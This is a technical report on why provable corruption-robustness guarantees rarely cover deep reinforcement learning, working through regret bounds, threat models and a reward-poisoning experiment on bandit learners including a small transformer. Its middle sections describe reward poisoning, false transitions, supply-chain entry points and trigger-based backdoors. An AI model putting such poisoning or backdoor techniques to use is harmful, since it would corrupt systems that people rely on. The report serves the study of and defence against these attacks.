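# Why provable corruption robustness seldom protects deep reinforcement learning

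## Corruption guarantees, deep reinforcement learning pipelines and the ways to poison them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program (the agent, or learner) takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in a neural network, which lets it work from camera images and sensor readings that have too many possible values to list in a table. Its applications include autonomous vehicles, nuclear fusion control and cyber defence (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*).

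A reinforcement learning agent may learn from false data. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of click fraud in online advertising and patients in clinical trials who do not follow their prescriptions. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adds the chatbot that a small group of users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks. Corruption robustness is a learner's ability to perform well on the true task even when an adversary has altered some of its training data. Theorists have proved that a range of algorithms have this ability, mostly in problems with few states or a linear structure. Zhang and colleagues objected that most of this work does not carry over to real problems, which have large state and action spaces. This report examines the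 gap between those proofs and the neural policies that people train.

### The task, its value and the regret of a learner

Suppose a cart carries parcels through a warehouse. Each run starts at the loading dock, where the cart can turn left onto a ramp or right into a corridor. From the ramp, it reaches the packing station nine times in ten. From the corridor, which is often blocked, it reaches the station six times in ten and otherwise stays where it is. The cart earns a reward of 1 if it is at the station at the third and last step, and nothing otherwise.

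A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard formal description of such a task. It consists of a set of states (dock, ramp, corridor, station), a set of actions (left, right), a rule for the probability of each next state, and a rule for the reward. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. One run is an episode, and its number of steps is the horizon H, here 3. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "turn left at the dock".

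The value of a policy is the average total reward it earns in an episode, which is 0.9 for turning left and 0.6 for turning right. A value function gives the average total reward from each state onwards, so the ramp has value 0.9 and the station has value 1. An action-value function, usually written Q, gives this quantity for each pair of state and action. Under the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. Learners use this equation to work backwards from the station to the dock, so a false reward at the station also affects the value estimates for earlier states.

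Tasks without a fixed end use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, the cart's reward, two steps ahead of the dock, counts for 0.81, and the value of turning left falls to 0.729. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) calls 1/(1 − γ), here 10 steps, the effective horizon.

Regret is the total reward a learner loses during training compared with always following the best policy on the clean task. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes it as the expected loss from following the learner's policy instead of the optimal one. The cart loses 0.3 in reward on every right turn, so 400 right turns in 10,000 runs add up to a regret of 120. Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, because the average loss per episode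 then tends to zero. *Open Problem* (2024) calls this property by its usual name, "no-regret". If regret grows like √T, it is about 100 after 10,000 runs and about 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per run shrinks tenfold.

Regret under corruption can be defined in more than one way. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measure it only on the uncorrupted task, so a false report that the ramp failed adds regret only if it moves the cart to the corridor. Lykouris and colleagues start with a definition that also counts what the learner loses during the corrupted episodes. They bound this regret by the clean-task regret plus CH, because each of the C corrupted episodes can add at most H when no single reward exceeds 1.

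### How a guarantee reads

A typical theorem bounds regret, with high probability, by the sum of a clean term and a term in C. The clean term is the regret that learning would incur with honest data. C is the corruption budget, the total corruption the adversary may introduce over training. For problems with finitely many states and actions, *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) proves a bound of the form √T + C.

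Taken at face value, the formula √T + C gives a bound of 150 for T = 10,000 runs and C = 50. The cart would lose 3,000 if it turned right every time, which is its largest possible loss, so a bound of 150 would be a meaningful guarantee. If the formula were C√T, the same figures would give 5,000, which is vacuous because the loss can never exceed 3,000 anyway. The theorem's full bound is larger than the short formula suggests, however, because the formula leaves out logarithms and factors that depend on the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

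The unit of C varies between papers. Lykouris and colleagues count corrupted episodes, regardless of how small the change in each is. Chen and colleagues add up the sizes of the changes, with one budget for rewards and another for transitions. An adversary who lowers the station's reward from 1 to 0.9 in 100 runs adds 100 to the total by the first measure and 10 by the second. Cutting the ramp's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.4 in a single run uses 1 from the transition budget, because the probability of success falls by 0.5 and that of failure rises by 0.5. Some authors write ζ for a budget summed by size.

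Theorems also differ in whether the learner must know the corruption budget C. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) assumes that the learner knows it. Wei and colleagues point out that the learner rarely knows C in practice, so their algorithm runs several base learners side by side, each with a different guess at C. A learner that assumes a large C wastes effort when most of the data are uncorrupted, while one that assumes a small C goes wrong when much of the data is corrupted.

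The other common way to limit the adversary is ε-contamination, a threat model developed in robust statistics for fixed datasets. The adversary knows the data and the algorithm, and may change a fraction ε of the data points arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues extended this model to learning by interaction. At every step, their adversary observes the state, action, reward and next state, and may then replace the reward and next state with any others. It may tamper with at most εK of the K episodes.

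When the adversary can corrupt a fixed fraction ε of runs, the number of corrupted runs grows in proportion to the data. A budget of √T amounts to one run in a hundred after 10,000 runs and one in a thousand after a million, whereas ε = 1% stays at one in a hundred. If the adversary can rewrite 40% of all runs, it can make the ramp appear to succeed half the time, which is worse than the corridor, however long the cart practises. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited data, no algorithm can guarantee a policy closer to the best one than a gap proportional to ε and to the effective horizon. Guarantees against a fixed fraction of corruption therefore tend to bound how far the final policy falls short, as a function of ε.

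The two models are related by C = εT, where C is the corruption budget and ε is the fraction of the T episodes that are corrupted. A bound of √T + C on the total loss therefore allows an average loss of about 1/√T + ε per episode. This conversion is safe only if both theorems assume the adversary has the same information.

Regret bounds and ε-contamination bounds apply to an algorithm before anyone runs it. A certificate is computed for one trained policy and bounds how much the policy's action or return can change under a stated amount of poisoning.

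### Before or after the action

Suppose the cart is still exploring and turns left, toward the ramp, with probability 0.8. Theorists call an adversary weak if it must commit before the run. It can plan to falsify the ramp's reward, but the plan fails one time in five, when the cart turns right. A strong adversary sees the turn before choosing which reward to falsify, so it can avoid falsifying one the cart never collects.

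*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difference in timing is equivalent to a difference in how corruption is measured. The paper studies linear bandits, one-step problems in which each action is a vector of d numbers and the expected reward is linear in that vector. Suppose the adversary plans a falsification for every action in advance. The weak measure counts the largest planned change in each round, whether or not the learner takes that action, while the strong measure counts only the change to the action taken. If the plan is to take 0.5 off the ramp's reward in each of 100 runs, and the cart chooses the ramp in 80 of them, the weak total is 50 and the strong total is 40. A regret bound that holds with the strong total as C is a stronger guarantee, but the best achievable regret is higher per unit of corruption, growing with d rather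 than with √d as it does under the weak measure. Only a learner that randomises can achieve the √d rate, because a weak adversary does as much damage as a strong one when the learner's choices are predictable.

When episodes have many steps, an adversary has more moments at which it can decide what to corrupt. The adversary of Lykouris and colleagues sees the learner's randomised policy before each episode but not the random draw. Chen and colleagues call an adversary "cheated" if it decides after seeing the chosen policy, or even each state and action as they occur, and they expect a larger regret bound against it. The ε-contamination adversary also decides this late, as do most of the attackers that matter for deep learning, since someone who can write to a training record can usually read it first.

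### Tables, linear features and neural networks

How a theorem's bounds scale depends on how the learner represents its knowledge. In the tabular setting, the learner keeps a separate estimate for every pair of state and action, so the cart, with four states and two actions, has eight entries. A falsified record directly disturbs one entry, and honest records of the same pair dilute its effect over time. However, the bounds grow with the number of states and actions.

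A linear MDP replaces the table with a feature vector φ(s, a) of d numbers for each state s and action a. In the definition of *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019), both the dynamics and the reward are linear in these features:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)  and  r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ,

where P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, r is the expected reward, and the learner does not know μ and θ. It follows that the action values of every policy are linear in φ as well, so that the learner has d numbers to estimate at each step of the episode, however many states there are. The table is a special case. *Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) spells out the construction: give each pair its own position in the vector, with a 1 there and zeros elsewhere,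 which makes d = 8 for the cart. The gain comes when d is far smaller than the number of pairs. The catch lies in who supplies φ. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) assumes, as is usual, that the feature map is available to the agent from the start.

Theorems for general function approximation allow other families of value functions, as long as some measure of the family's complexity stays small. Wei and colleagues use the Bellman-eluder dimension, which roughly limits how long a learner can keep meeting situations that it cannot resolve from earlier data. These theorems may still not cover neural networks. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2021 that a related measure, the eluder dimension, was known to be small only for linear functions and their close relatives.

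A neural policy fits none of these settings because its features are learned. A linear theorem assumes that φ is given and trustworthy, but a network learns φ from the training data, which the adversary alters.

Training a deep network is also non-convex. Fitting a linear model by least squares has one best answer that a computer can find, but training a network has no such guarantee. The convex-optimisation paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that there are no convergence guarantees when a neural network approximates Q, though it cites an exception for two-layer networks. So for ordinary deep agents, even the clean term of a regret bound is usually unproven. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the instability to a combination of function approximation, learning from data that another policy collected, and bootstrapping, in which the network learns towards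 targets computed from its own estimates. Errors in those estimates can cause later errors even without an adversary.

Function approximation also generalises between similar inputs, which the same textbook calls the core reason to use it. If the cart has a camera, every picture of the ramp differs slightly from the last. A table would treat each picture as a new state and learn nothing from one about another, whereas a network applies what it learns from one picture to similar ones. It generalises from false data as readily as from true data, so one falsified reward can shift the estimates for pictures that the adversary never touched, although honest records of similar pictures pull the estimates the other way. A network can also learn to separate two nearly identical pictures by one small detail, such as a yellow sticker on the wall, if the training data make that detail useful.

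### Where outside data enter the pipeline

Vyas and colleagues divide the development of a deep reinforcement learning system into stages. Engineers fetch code or a pretrained network from a public repository and combine it with libraries, configuration files and wrappers (small programs that convert a simulator's output into the network's input format). In the build stage, they train the network. They then package the weights in a file and deploy it, perhaps with further updates.

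The build stage contains a loop in which a simulator or a real sensor produces an observation, the policy picks an action, and a reward and a new observation come back. The program writes this step into a buffer. Many value-based methods keep old steps in a replay buffer and repeatedly draw random batches from it, adjusting the network to move its predicted action values closer to their targets, so a single false record may enter many updates.

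Two variants change the source of the data. Offline reinforcement learning drops the simulator and learns a policy from a fixed log of past interactions. Learning from human feedback replaces the reward rule with people's ratings of outcomes. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies this second variant with a strong adversary who sees each honest label and may flip up to C of them. The learner knows only an upper limit on the number of flips and cannot ask for the same label twice.

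| Entry point | What comes in | What an adversary there can alter | Does a corruption budget cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, or another agent inside it | Next states and rewards | How the world responds to an action | Yes, in models that allow false transitions |
| Sensors | Observations | The input to the policy | In part, and only during training |
| Reward channel | The reward signal | The number that the learner tries to raise | Yes |
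| Replay buffer | Stored steps | Any field of a record that training will reuse | Yes for altered records, no for altered buffer code |
| Logged dataset | Complete past runs | Some of the records, before training starts | Yes, as a summed budget or a fraction ε |
| Human ratings | Labels that stand in for reward | Which outcome counts as better | Yes, in models that count flipped labels |
| Pretrained components | Weights and code | The policy itself, or the program that trains it | No |

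The last row deserves more attention than theorists give it. Vyas and colleagues observe that engineers treat buffers and similar parts as black boxes and rarely edit them, since even minor code changes can spoil training. They define the point of infection as the earliest compromised stage, which may come well before the first training step. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 2.6 billion downloads of pretrained models from the repository Hugging Face. Most of those models are presumably not for reinforcement learning, but its developers reuse other people's components in the same way.

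### What attackers want

Reward poisoning changes the rewards that a learner receives during training. The attacker may want a delivery cart to deliver less, or to adopt a particular policy, such as using the corridor past a shop that pays for the traffic. The attacker needs little access. *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021) describes an adversary who knows nothing about the learner, listens on the channel between environment and agent, and with some probability reverses the sign of the reward when the agent reaches a goal.

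An attacker who supplies false transitions makes the environment respond differently from the true task, so the learner is wrong about where an action leads. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks of this kind that steer agents towards a target policy while keeping the change in the environment small.

Perturbed observations exploit the sensitivity of neural networks to small changes in their input. Attackers mostly use them against a finished policy, where a slight change to the image causes the agent to take a bad action. According to the survey, the damage may take several steps to show, because one wrong action leads to states where the agent takes more wrong actions.

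A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger, a pattern in the observation or, in some backdoors, another agent's sequence of moves, makes the policy take the attacker's chosen action. The attacker wants ordinary performance to stay intact so that nobody looks for the fault. Liu, Cullen and colleagues contrast backdoors, which are almost undetectable until someone activates them, with poisoning that lowers overall performance, which is often evident at once. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is how often, or with what probability, the policy takes the attacker's action when the trigger is shown.

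A policy can satisfy a perfect corruption guarantee and still contain a working backdoor, because regret on the clean task does not measure how the policy responds to a trigger absent from that task. For example, a cart that turns left on every ordinary run but reverses off the ramp whenever it passes a yellow sticker has zero regret on the clean task if the sticker never appears there.

The amount of access an attack needs affects how seriously to take it. Liu, Cullen and colleagues object that earlier backdoor attacks often assume an attacker who can read and change the victim's observations or rewards during training. They argue that someone with that much access would have little need for a backdoor. In their own attack, the attacker supplies a pretrained opponent for the victim to practise against, and influences training only through that opponent's legal moves.

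### A moved cart and a misled camera

A changed transition and a changed observation can look alike in a log, but a changed transition alters the actual state. For example, the cart drives up the ramp, someone pushes it back to the dock, and the camera shows the dock. The log records the cart's position correctly but is misleading about what driving up the ramp does in the true task.

In the second case, the cart is in the corridor but a doctored image shows the ramp. The policy chooses an action suited to the ramp, while the outcome depends on the corridor. If this happens during training, the program wrongly attributes the corridor's failures to the ramp. If it happens after training, the image doesn't corrupt what the program has learned, but it still makes the policy act wrongly.

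Wu and colleagues separate the two with a partially observable MDP, which has one rule for how the true state changes and another for what the agent observes. The theorems on corrupted MDPs described above have no observation rule, because the learner sees the state directly. A theorem that lets a corrupted episode behave arbitrarily may still cover some falsified training images, with each corrupted episode using one unit of budget. It does not cover images doctored after training, because the budget applies only to training data and regret stops accumulating when training ends. The problem itself also changes, since earlier work reported in the survey found that, under worst-case changes to the observations, there may be no policy that is best from every state.

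### Three questions for every guarantee

To check whether a bound is informative for a particular system, one puts the actual number of states or features, the horizon, the number of episodes and the amount of corruption into the full theorem, including any stated constants, and compares the result with the largest possible loss. If the bound is larger, it is vacuous, even if its rate is good. For a neural policy, there may be no value to use for the number of features, d, in which case the theorem provides no guarantee.

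A corruption guarantee covers an attack only if its threat model matches the attack's entry point, timing and intended harm. A proof against an adversary who chooses the corruption before the episode does not guarantee anything against one who edits the buffer afterwards. An attacker who plants a trigger can stay within the corruption budget and still succeed, because the theorem bounds a loss that the attacker isn't trying to cause.

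When a proof does not cover the neural version of an algorithm, the evidence for robustness has to come from experiments, and it is only as strong as the attacks they include. Random noise in the rewards is a weak attack. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is much harder to withstand, and a defence tested only against random noise may owe its good results to the fact that the attack was not designed to defeat it. An idea taken from a theorem may still work on a neural policy even if the theorem does not apply at that scale, and surviving an adaptive attack is good evidence that it does.

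## Regret bounds for tabular and linear problems, applied at deep learning scale

Between 2019 and 2023, theorists improved these regret bounds so that corruption adds to the √T term instead of multiplying it, first for tabular problems and then for linear and more general models. On a task as small as the cart's, this can make a vacuous bound useful. But with the feature counts and episode lengths of deep reinforcement learning, even the best of these bounds stays vacuous for longer than anyone could train.

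### From C√T to √T + C

Lykouris and colleagues proved a regret bound for tabular MDPs with a corruption term that grows roughly as C√T, where C is the number of corrupted episodes and T is the total number of episodes. If the rewards in an episode sum to at most 1, regret can never exceed T, so the bound becomes vacuous once C is about √T. For a learner with a million episodes, that means corrupting one episode in a thousand. Their bound for linear MDPs has a C²√T term and becomes vacuous when C reaches the fourth root of T, which is about 32 episodes in a million. Chen and colleagues removed the product with √T but kept a C² term, so their bound also becomes vacuous when C is about √T.

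Wei and colleagues reduced the corruption term in the tabular regret bound to C itself. Each of their base learners uses an estimate of C and has a regret bound that holds if the estimate is high enough. The algorithm divides episodes among the learners to keep these bounds roughly equal, a technique called regret balancing. If a learner falls further behind than its bound allows, its estimate must be too low.

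The table compares the leading terms for a million episodes, where the largest possible regret is 1,000,000. It ignores all other factors and the differences in how the papers count C.

| Bound | Leading terms | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, tables | (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | vacuous | vacuous |
| Chen and colleagues, tables | √T + C² | 11,000 | vacuous | vacuous |
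| Wei and colleagues, linear MDPs, efficient algorithm | √((1 + C)T) | 10,000 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| Wei and colleagues, tables | √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

The other factors matter even for the cart. For a base learner that knows C, Wei and colleagues give the bound as √(SAT) + S²A + SAC, multiplied by a polynomial in the horizon and a logarithm, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With four states, two actions, 10,000 runs and C = 50, the sum is 715, and the largest possible loss is 3,000. If the bound may fail one time in a hundred, the logarithm is about 16, and multiplying by it just once would raise the bound to more than 11,000, making it vacuous. After a million runs, the same calculation gives about 67,000, which is a meaningful guarantee because the largest possible loss is then 300,000.

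Wei and colleagues also prove a version in which the clean term is the smaller of √T and 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in value between the best and second-best policies. The cart's gap is 0.3, so its clean term stops growing at about 3, ignoring logarithms. A neural policy would gain little from this, because a tiny change to its weights usually gives another policy almost as good, which makes Δ close to zero.

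### Why the loss must grow with C

No algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to C. Suppose the cart is in one of two warehouses. In the first, the ramp works nine times in ten and nobody interferes. In the second, the ramp works three times in ten, but an adversary changes outcomes so that it appears to work nine times in ten. The corridor works six times in ten in both warehouses.

In the second warehouse, each run up the ramp uses 0.6 units of the adversary's budget C, and the cart loses 0.3 in reward. Until the budget runs out, the cart sees the same data in both warehouses. If it takes the ramp C/0.6 times, it loses C/2 in the second warehouse. If it takes the ramp less often, it loses 0.3 on nearly every run in the first, which is far worse over a long training period. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour,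 2026) credits the lower bound that matches √T + C to 2021 work by Wu and others (not the Wu of the security survey).

In linear problems, the unavoidable loss also grows with the number of features. Suppose a learner has d unrelated actions, one better than the rest. A strong adversary can hide the best action by lowering its reward whenever the learner tries it, using its corruption budget C only on those rounds. The learner must try every action about C times before it can rule that action out, so its loss is on the order of dC. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* traces this lower bound to earlier work and notes that it holds even with only about d actions.

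A budget for total corruption also works poorly for some kinds of fault. Schlisselberg and colleagues point out that if a single state or step behaves adversarially in every episode, C grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and the bounds grow with it. If someone tampers with one ramp on every run, the total corruption eventually exceeds any fixed budget, even if the rest of the warehouse is unaffected.

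They study this case, with Λ adversarial steps per episode and all other transitions uncorrupted. Their regret bound still grows only as the square root of the number of episodes, but it is multiplied by S^Λ. With one adversarial step, the cart's bound is 48 times the square root of the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, or 48,000 after a million episodes. With more adversarial steps or more states, the factor soon becomes enormous. They also measure the learner against the best policy for the transitions that actually occurred, whereas the corruption bounds above measure it on the clean task.

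The same difference explains a result that seems to beat the lower bound. In *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026) let the adversary corrupt only the losses, which act as negative rewards. Their corruption term is √(UC), where U is a clean-data term that grows only with the square of log T, so for large C the corruption term is smaller than C. However, they measure regret on the corrupted losses, so a learner that the adversary fools into the wrong policy may have very little regret by this measure.

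### How false records spread in a linear model

A linear model uses the same d parameters for every state and action instead of separate table entries, so a false record changes all d parameters and alters the estimates for other states and actions.

Standard algorithms for linear problems fit past rewards by least squares and keep a confidence set of every model that fits the data within a certain radius. They act on the most optimistic model in the set. If the radius is large enough to include the true model, the action they choose is either good or reveals something useful. Corruption can push the true model out of the set unless the squared radius grows by about C, which adds about √C to the radius. Regret is roughly the radius times √T, so corruption adds about √(CT) to it.

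Wei and colleagues show that straightforward extensions of two standard algorithms have regret of this order, so a better proof would not lower the bound for them. At a million episodes and C = 1,000, that regret is about 32,000, compared with 2,000 for √T + C. Their own algorithm achieves √T + C for linear MDPs, but it requires too much computation to run.

### Giving uncertain records less weight

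In *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits and Markov Decision Processes*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023) proved a bound that adds a term for corruption to the regret expected without it. Their method, which takes little computation in the linear case, gives less weight to records from parts of the problem that the learner has barely explored. They adapted it from work by He and colleagues (2022) on linear contextual bandits, which are one-step problems in which the situation changes from round to round.

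The learner first measures how unfamiliar each record is. If φ is the record's feature vector, its uncertainty is

u = √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), with Λ = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over earlier records,

where λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The matrix Λ keeps track of how much data the learner has in each direction, so u is large when φ points in a direction with little data. In a table with λ = 1, the uncertainty is simply 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier records of the same state and action.

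The learner then weights each record by min(1, α/u) in the least-squares fit, where α is a threshold it sets in advance. At α = 0.1, the cart's first record of turning left has uncertainty 1 and weight 0.1, the 25th has uncertainty 0.2 and weight 0.5, and records from the hundredth on have full weight. An adversary who falsifies the first record, when there is nothing to contradict it, therefore has a tenth of the influence that an ordinary fit would give.

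This weight stops the confidence radius, β, from growing. On a record with uncertainty u, the fitted model can be wrong by up to about βu. A false reward of size c adds the product of c and this error, βuc, to the squared radius. Multiplying by the weight α/u cancels u and leaves αβc, so the limit is the same for familiar and unfamiliar records. Records with full weight have u below α, so the same limit holds for them.

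The corruption adds up to at most αβζ, up to a constant, where ζ is the corruption budget, measured by total size. Ye and colleagues set α to √(ln N)/ζ, where ln N measures the size of the model family. The corruption then adds only about √(ln N) to the radius, the same as ordinary noise.

Downweighting slows learning because uncorrupted records from unexplored regions also get little weight. The uncertainties of all such records add up to at most about dim/α, where dim measures the complexity of the model family (d, for a one-step linear problem). The learner loses up to β times this sum. Because β is about √(ln N), this loss comes to ζ · dim, which is the corruption term of the final bound.

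There is some tension in the method, because the learner's bonus for uncertainty leads it to choose actions where it is uncertain, and it then gives less weight to the data it collects there.

For tasks with several steps, Ye and colleagues run the weighted fit backwards from the last step. At each step the target is the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, so a false transition corrupts the target just as a false reward does. For nonlinear models, they replace u with a ratio. The numerator is how far a model that fits the old records can differ from the fitted model on the new record, and the denominator is how much the two models differ on the old records. The linear proof relies on linear functions staying linear when scaled down. The equivalent property fails for other families of functions, so Ye and colleagues sort records into groups with similar uncertainty,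 within which the weights nearly cancel.

The general bound is √(TH · dim · ln N) + ζ · dim, with dim now summed over the H steps. For a linear MDP, dim is about Hd and ln N is about d², which gives

√(TH²d³) + ζHd.

The regret bound holds against a strong adversary, but the learner must know the corruption level ζ or guess a value at least as large. If the true corruption exceeds the guess, only the trivial bound T remains. A guess of √T adds Hd√T to the bound, which is smaller than the term that applies without corruption.

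### The bound at the size of a neural network

Ye and colleagues scale the rewards to sum to at most 1 in each episode, so the regret is at most T. The bound is therefore informative only if both of its terms are below T. Allowing rewards of up to 1 per step would multiply both the regret and its maximum by H, which would not change the comparison.

Suppose d = 512, a common width for the last hidden layer of an agent that learns from images, and H = 1,000, the episode length in many simulated robot tasks. Constants and logarithms aside, the first term falls below T only when T exceeds H²d³, which is about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ episodes. At a million simulated steps per second, that would take more than 4,000 years. The second term falls below T only if ζ/T is under 1/(Hd), or about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The budget applies to each of the H steps separately, so at any one step the adversary may make at most one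 full-sized change per 512,000 episodes.

The same formula gives reasonable figures for small problems. The middle row of the table is an invented task with features designed by hand.

| Task | d | H | Episodes before the first term falls below T | Corruption ζ/T at which the second term reaches T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cart | 8 | 3 | 4,608 | 1 in 24 |
| Hand-designed features | 50 | 100 | 1.25 × 10⁹ | 1 in 5,000 |
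| Size of a neural policy | 512 | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1 in 512,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they omit logarithmic factors that raise the bound. In one lemma behind the corruption term, two of these factors multiply to about 900 at this scale. Even so, the bounds have improved greatly since 2021. Ye and colleagues quote the earlier linear bound of Wei and colleagues as Hd^4.5 √T + Hd⁴ζ, which at the same d and H would be vacuous for the first 2.4 × 10³⁰ episodes.

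A vacuous bound is an upper limit on the loss that holds for every linear MDP with d features and every adversary within the budget. The algorithm may do far better on the tasks that people care about, though the bound gives no reason to expect it. A lower bound is evidence of failure, but only on the problem used to prove it. With 512 unrelated actions and one hidden best action, the dC lower bound implies that a strong adversary who corrupts more than about one round in 512 can make any algorithm's loss grow in proportion to T. Few real tasks have this structure.

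The calculation also treats the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as the features of a linear MDP, although nothing ensures that rewards and transitions are linear in those features.

### The eluder dimension of a neural network

The bound for general models doesn't need linear features, but its usefulness for neural networks depends on dim, the eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the number of times a learner can be wrong about new data after fitting everything it has already seen.

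The precise definition uses a tolerance ε, which is not the contamination fraction. A new point is independent of the earlier points if two functions in the family differ by more than ε on it, even though their squared differences on the earlier points add up to at most ε². The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is independent of those before it, at some tolerance of ε or more. For linear and closely related functions, it grows in proportion to d. Ye and colleagues cite a proof that it is of order d² ln(1/ε) for quadratic functions.

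The eluder dimension of a neural network can be exponentially large, even if the network is a single rectified linear unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a set of input vectors all have length 1 and are at least 60 degrees apart, so that the inner product of any two is at most 1/2. For each vector v in the set, the unit that computes max(0, v·x − 1/2) outputs 1/2 at v and zero at all the others. A learner that has seen only zeros at the other vectors can't tell this unit from one that always outputs zero, so each vector it hasn't tried may still give 1/2. The largest possible set of such vectors grows exponentially with the dimension of the input, and in 1,000 dimensions it contains more than 10⁶⁰ vectors.

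With a dimension that large, ζ · dim exceeds T for any non-negligible corruption. The argument for this size covers every function a network could represent, including ones that are zero almost everywhere with a spike at one point. Training may well not produce such functions, in which case a measure based only on the functions it does produce could be much smaller. But the theorem uses the eluder dimension of the whole family, so its bound would stay the same.

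Wei and colleagues use the Bellman-eluder dimension, which is small for more problems than the eluder dimension is, so the later result does not replace theirs. Their bound for that wider class is √((1 + C)T), and they left open whether a bound of √T + C is possible.

### What a computer can run, and what is still open

Several of these algorithms are purely theoretical. In their comparison, Wei and colleagues list two of their own algorithms as computationally inefficient, the √T + C algorithm for linear MDPs and the one for the Bellman-eluder class, along with Chen and colleagues' algorithm for tabular problems. The Bellman-eluder algorithm is inefficient because its planning step requires a search over all the value functions that are still plausible.

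The method of Ye and colleagues is efficient as long as a computer can solve the weighted regression. In the linear case, any laptop can do this with d = 512, where the matrix Λ has 262,144 entries. For a neural network the regression is non-convex, and finding the uncertainty of each record takes another search over networks that fit the past data. Ye and colleagues also assume a family of bonus functions that is simple enough for the proof. Later work on offline data approximates these searches and tests the approximations on neural networks.

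Even one-step linear problems are not fully settled. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, from October 2026, deals with linear bandits in which the true rewards may change adversarially every round and a strong adversary falsifies what the learner sees. The best earlier bound was √(d³T) + dC, whose first term is larger than the rate without corruption by a factor of √d.

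The obstacle is a standard method for estimating the reward of every action from the one the learner tried, which divides the observed reward by the probability of having chosen that action. If the learner picks an action one time in a hundred, it multiplies the reward by 100. A strong adversary can wait for those rounds, when any corruption is also multiplied by 100. The new algorithm limits how much any one observation can change an estimate, however rare the action was. This resembles uncertainty weighting, which also guards against rare records with a large influence.

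The resulting bound is d√T + dC, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. At d = 512, the first term falls below T after about 262,000 rounds instead of 134 million. For general action sets, however, the algorithm works through a grid of actions whose size grows exponentially with d, and finding an efficient algorithm with the same bound is an open problem.

### A trained attacker against provably robust bandits

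Few papers have tested such algorithms against an attacker that learns. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) did so for bandits, comparing two robust algorithms with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The transformer's weights stay fixed after training, but it learns a new task in context, choosing each action after reading the list of its past actions and rewards. An attacker who falsifies rewards in that list therefore poisons the data the transformer learns from.

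Each task had five actions with average rewards between 0 and 1, and lasted 500 steps. The attacker added a separate fixed amount to each action's reward. At each step, the learner received the falsified reward with probability ε, which was 0.4 in the main tests. The attacker's budget B = 3 was a soft limit on the length of the vector formed by the five amounts, enforced by a penalty during training. For each algorithm, Sasnauskas and colleagues trained attackers to make that algorithm lose as much as possible.

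The transformer trained on 200 tasks at once, against an attacker for each task that kept improving alongside it. After every round, the transformer learned to use the poisoned history to predict the best action, supplied by an oracle.

The robust baselines were crUCB and robust Thompson sampling. Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, designed crUCB for unreliable human ratings in education. An ordinary upper-confidence-bound algorithm (UCB) averages the rewards of each action, adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the action with the highest total. The version of crUCB in the test first discards each action's highest and lowest rewards to remove extreme false values. Thompson sampling chooses actions at random according to how likely each is to be the best, and the robust version adds an allowance for corruption.

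The table shows regret over 500 steps at ε = 0.4. For comparison, choosing actions at random would give an average regret of about 167. The "adaptive attacker" adjusts its attack based on the whole history.

| Learner | No attack | Random shifts | Fixed attacker trained against this learner | Adaptive attacker trained against the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained transformer | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 | 88.1 |
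| Transformer without that training | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 | 97.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 | 90.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling, tuned | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 | 94.3 |
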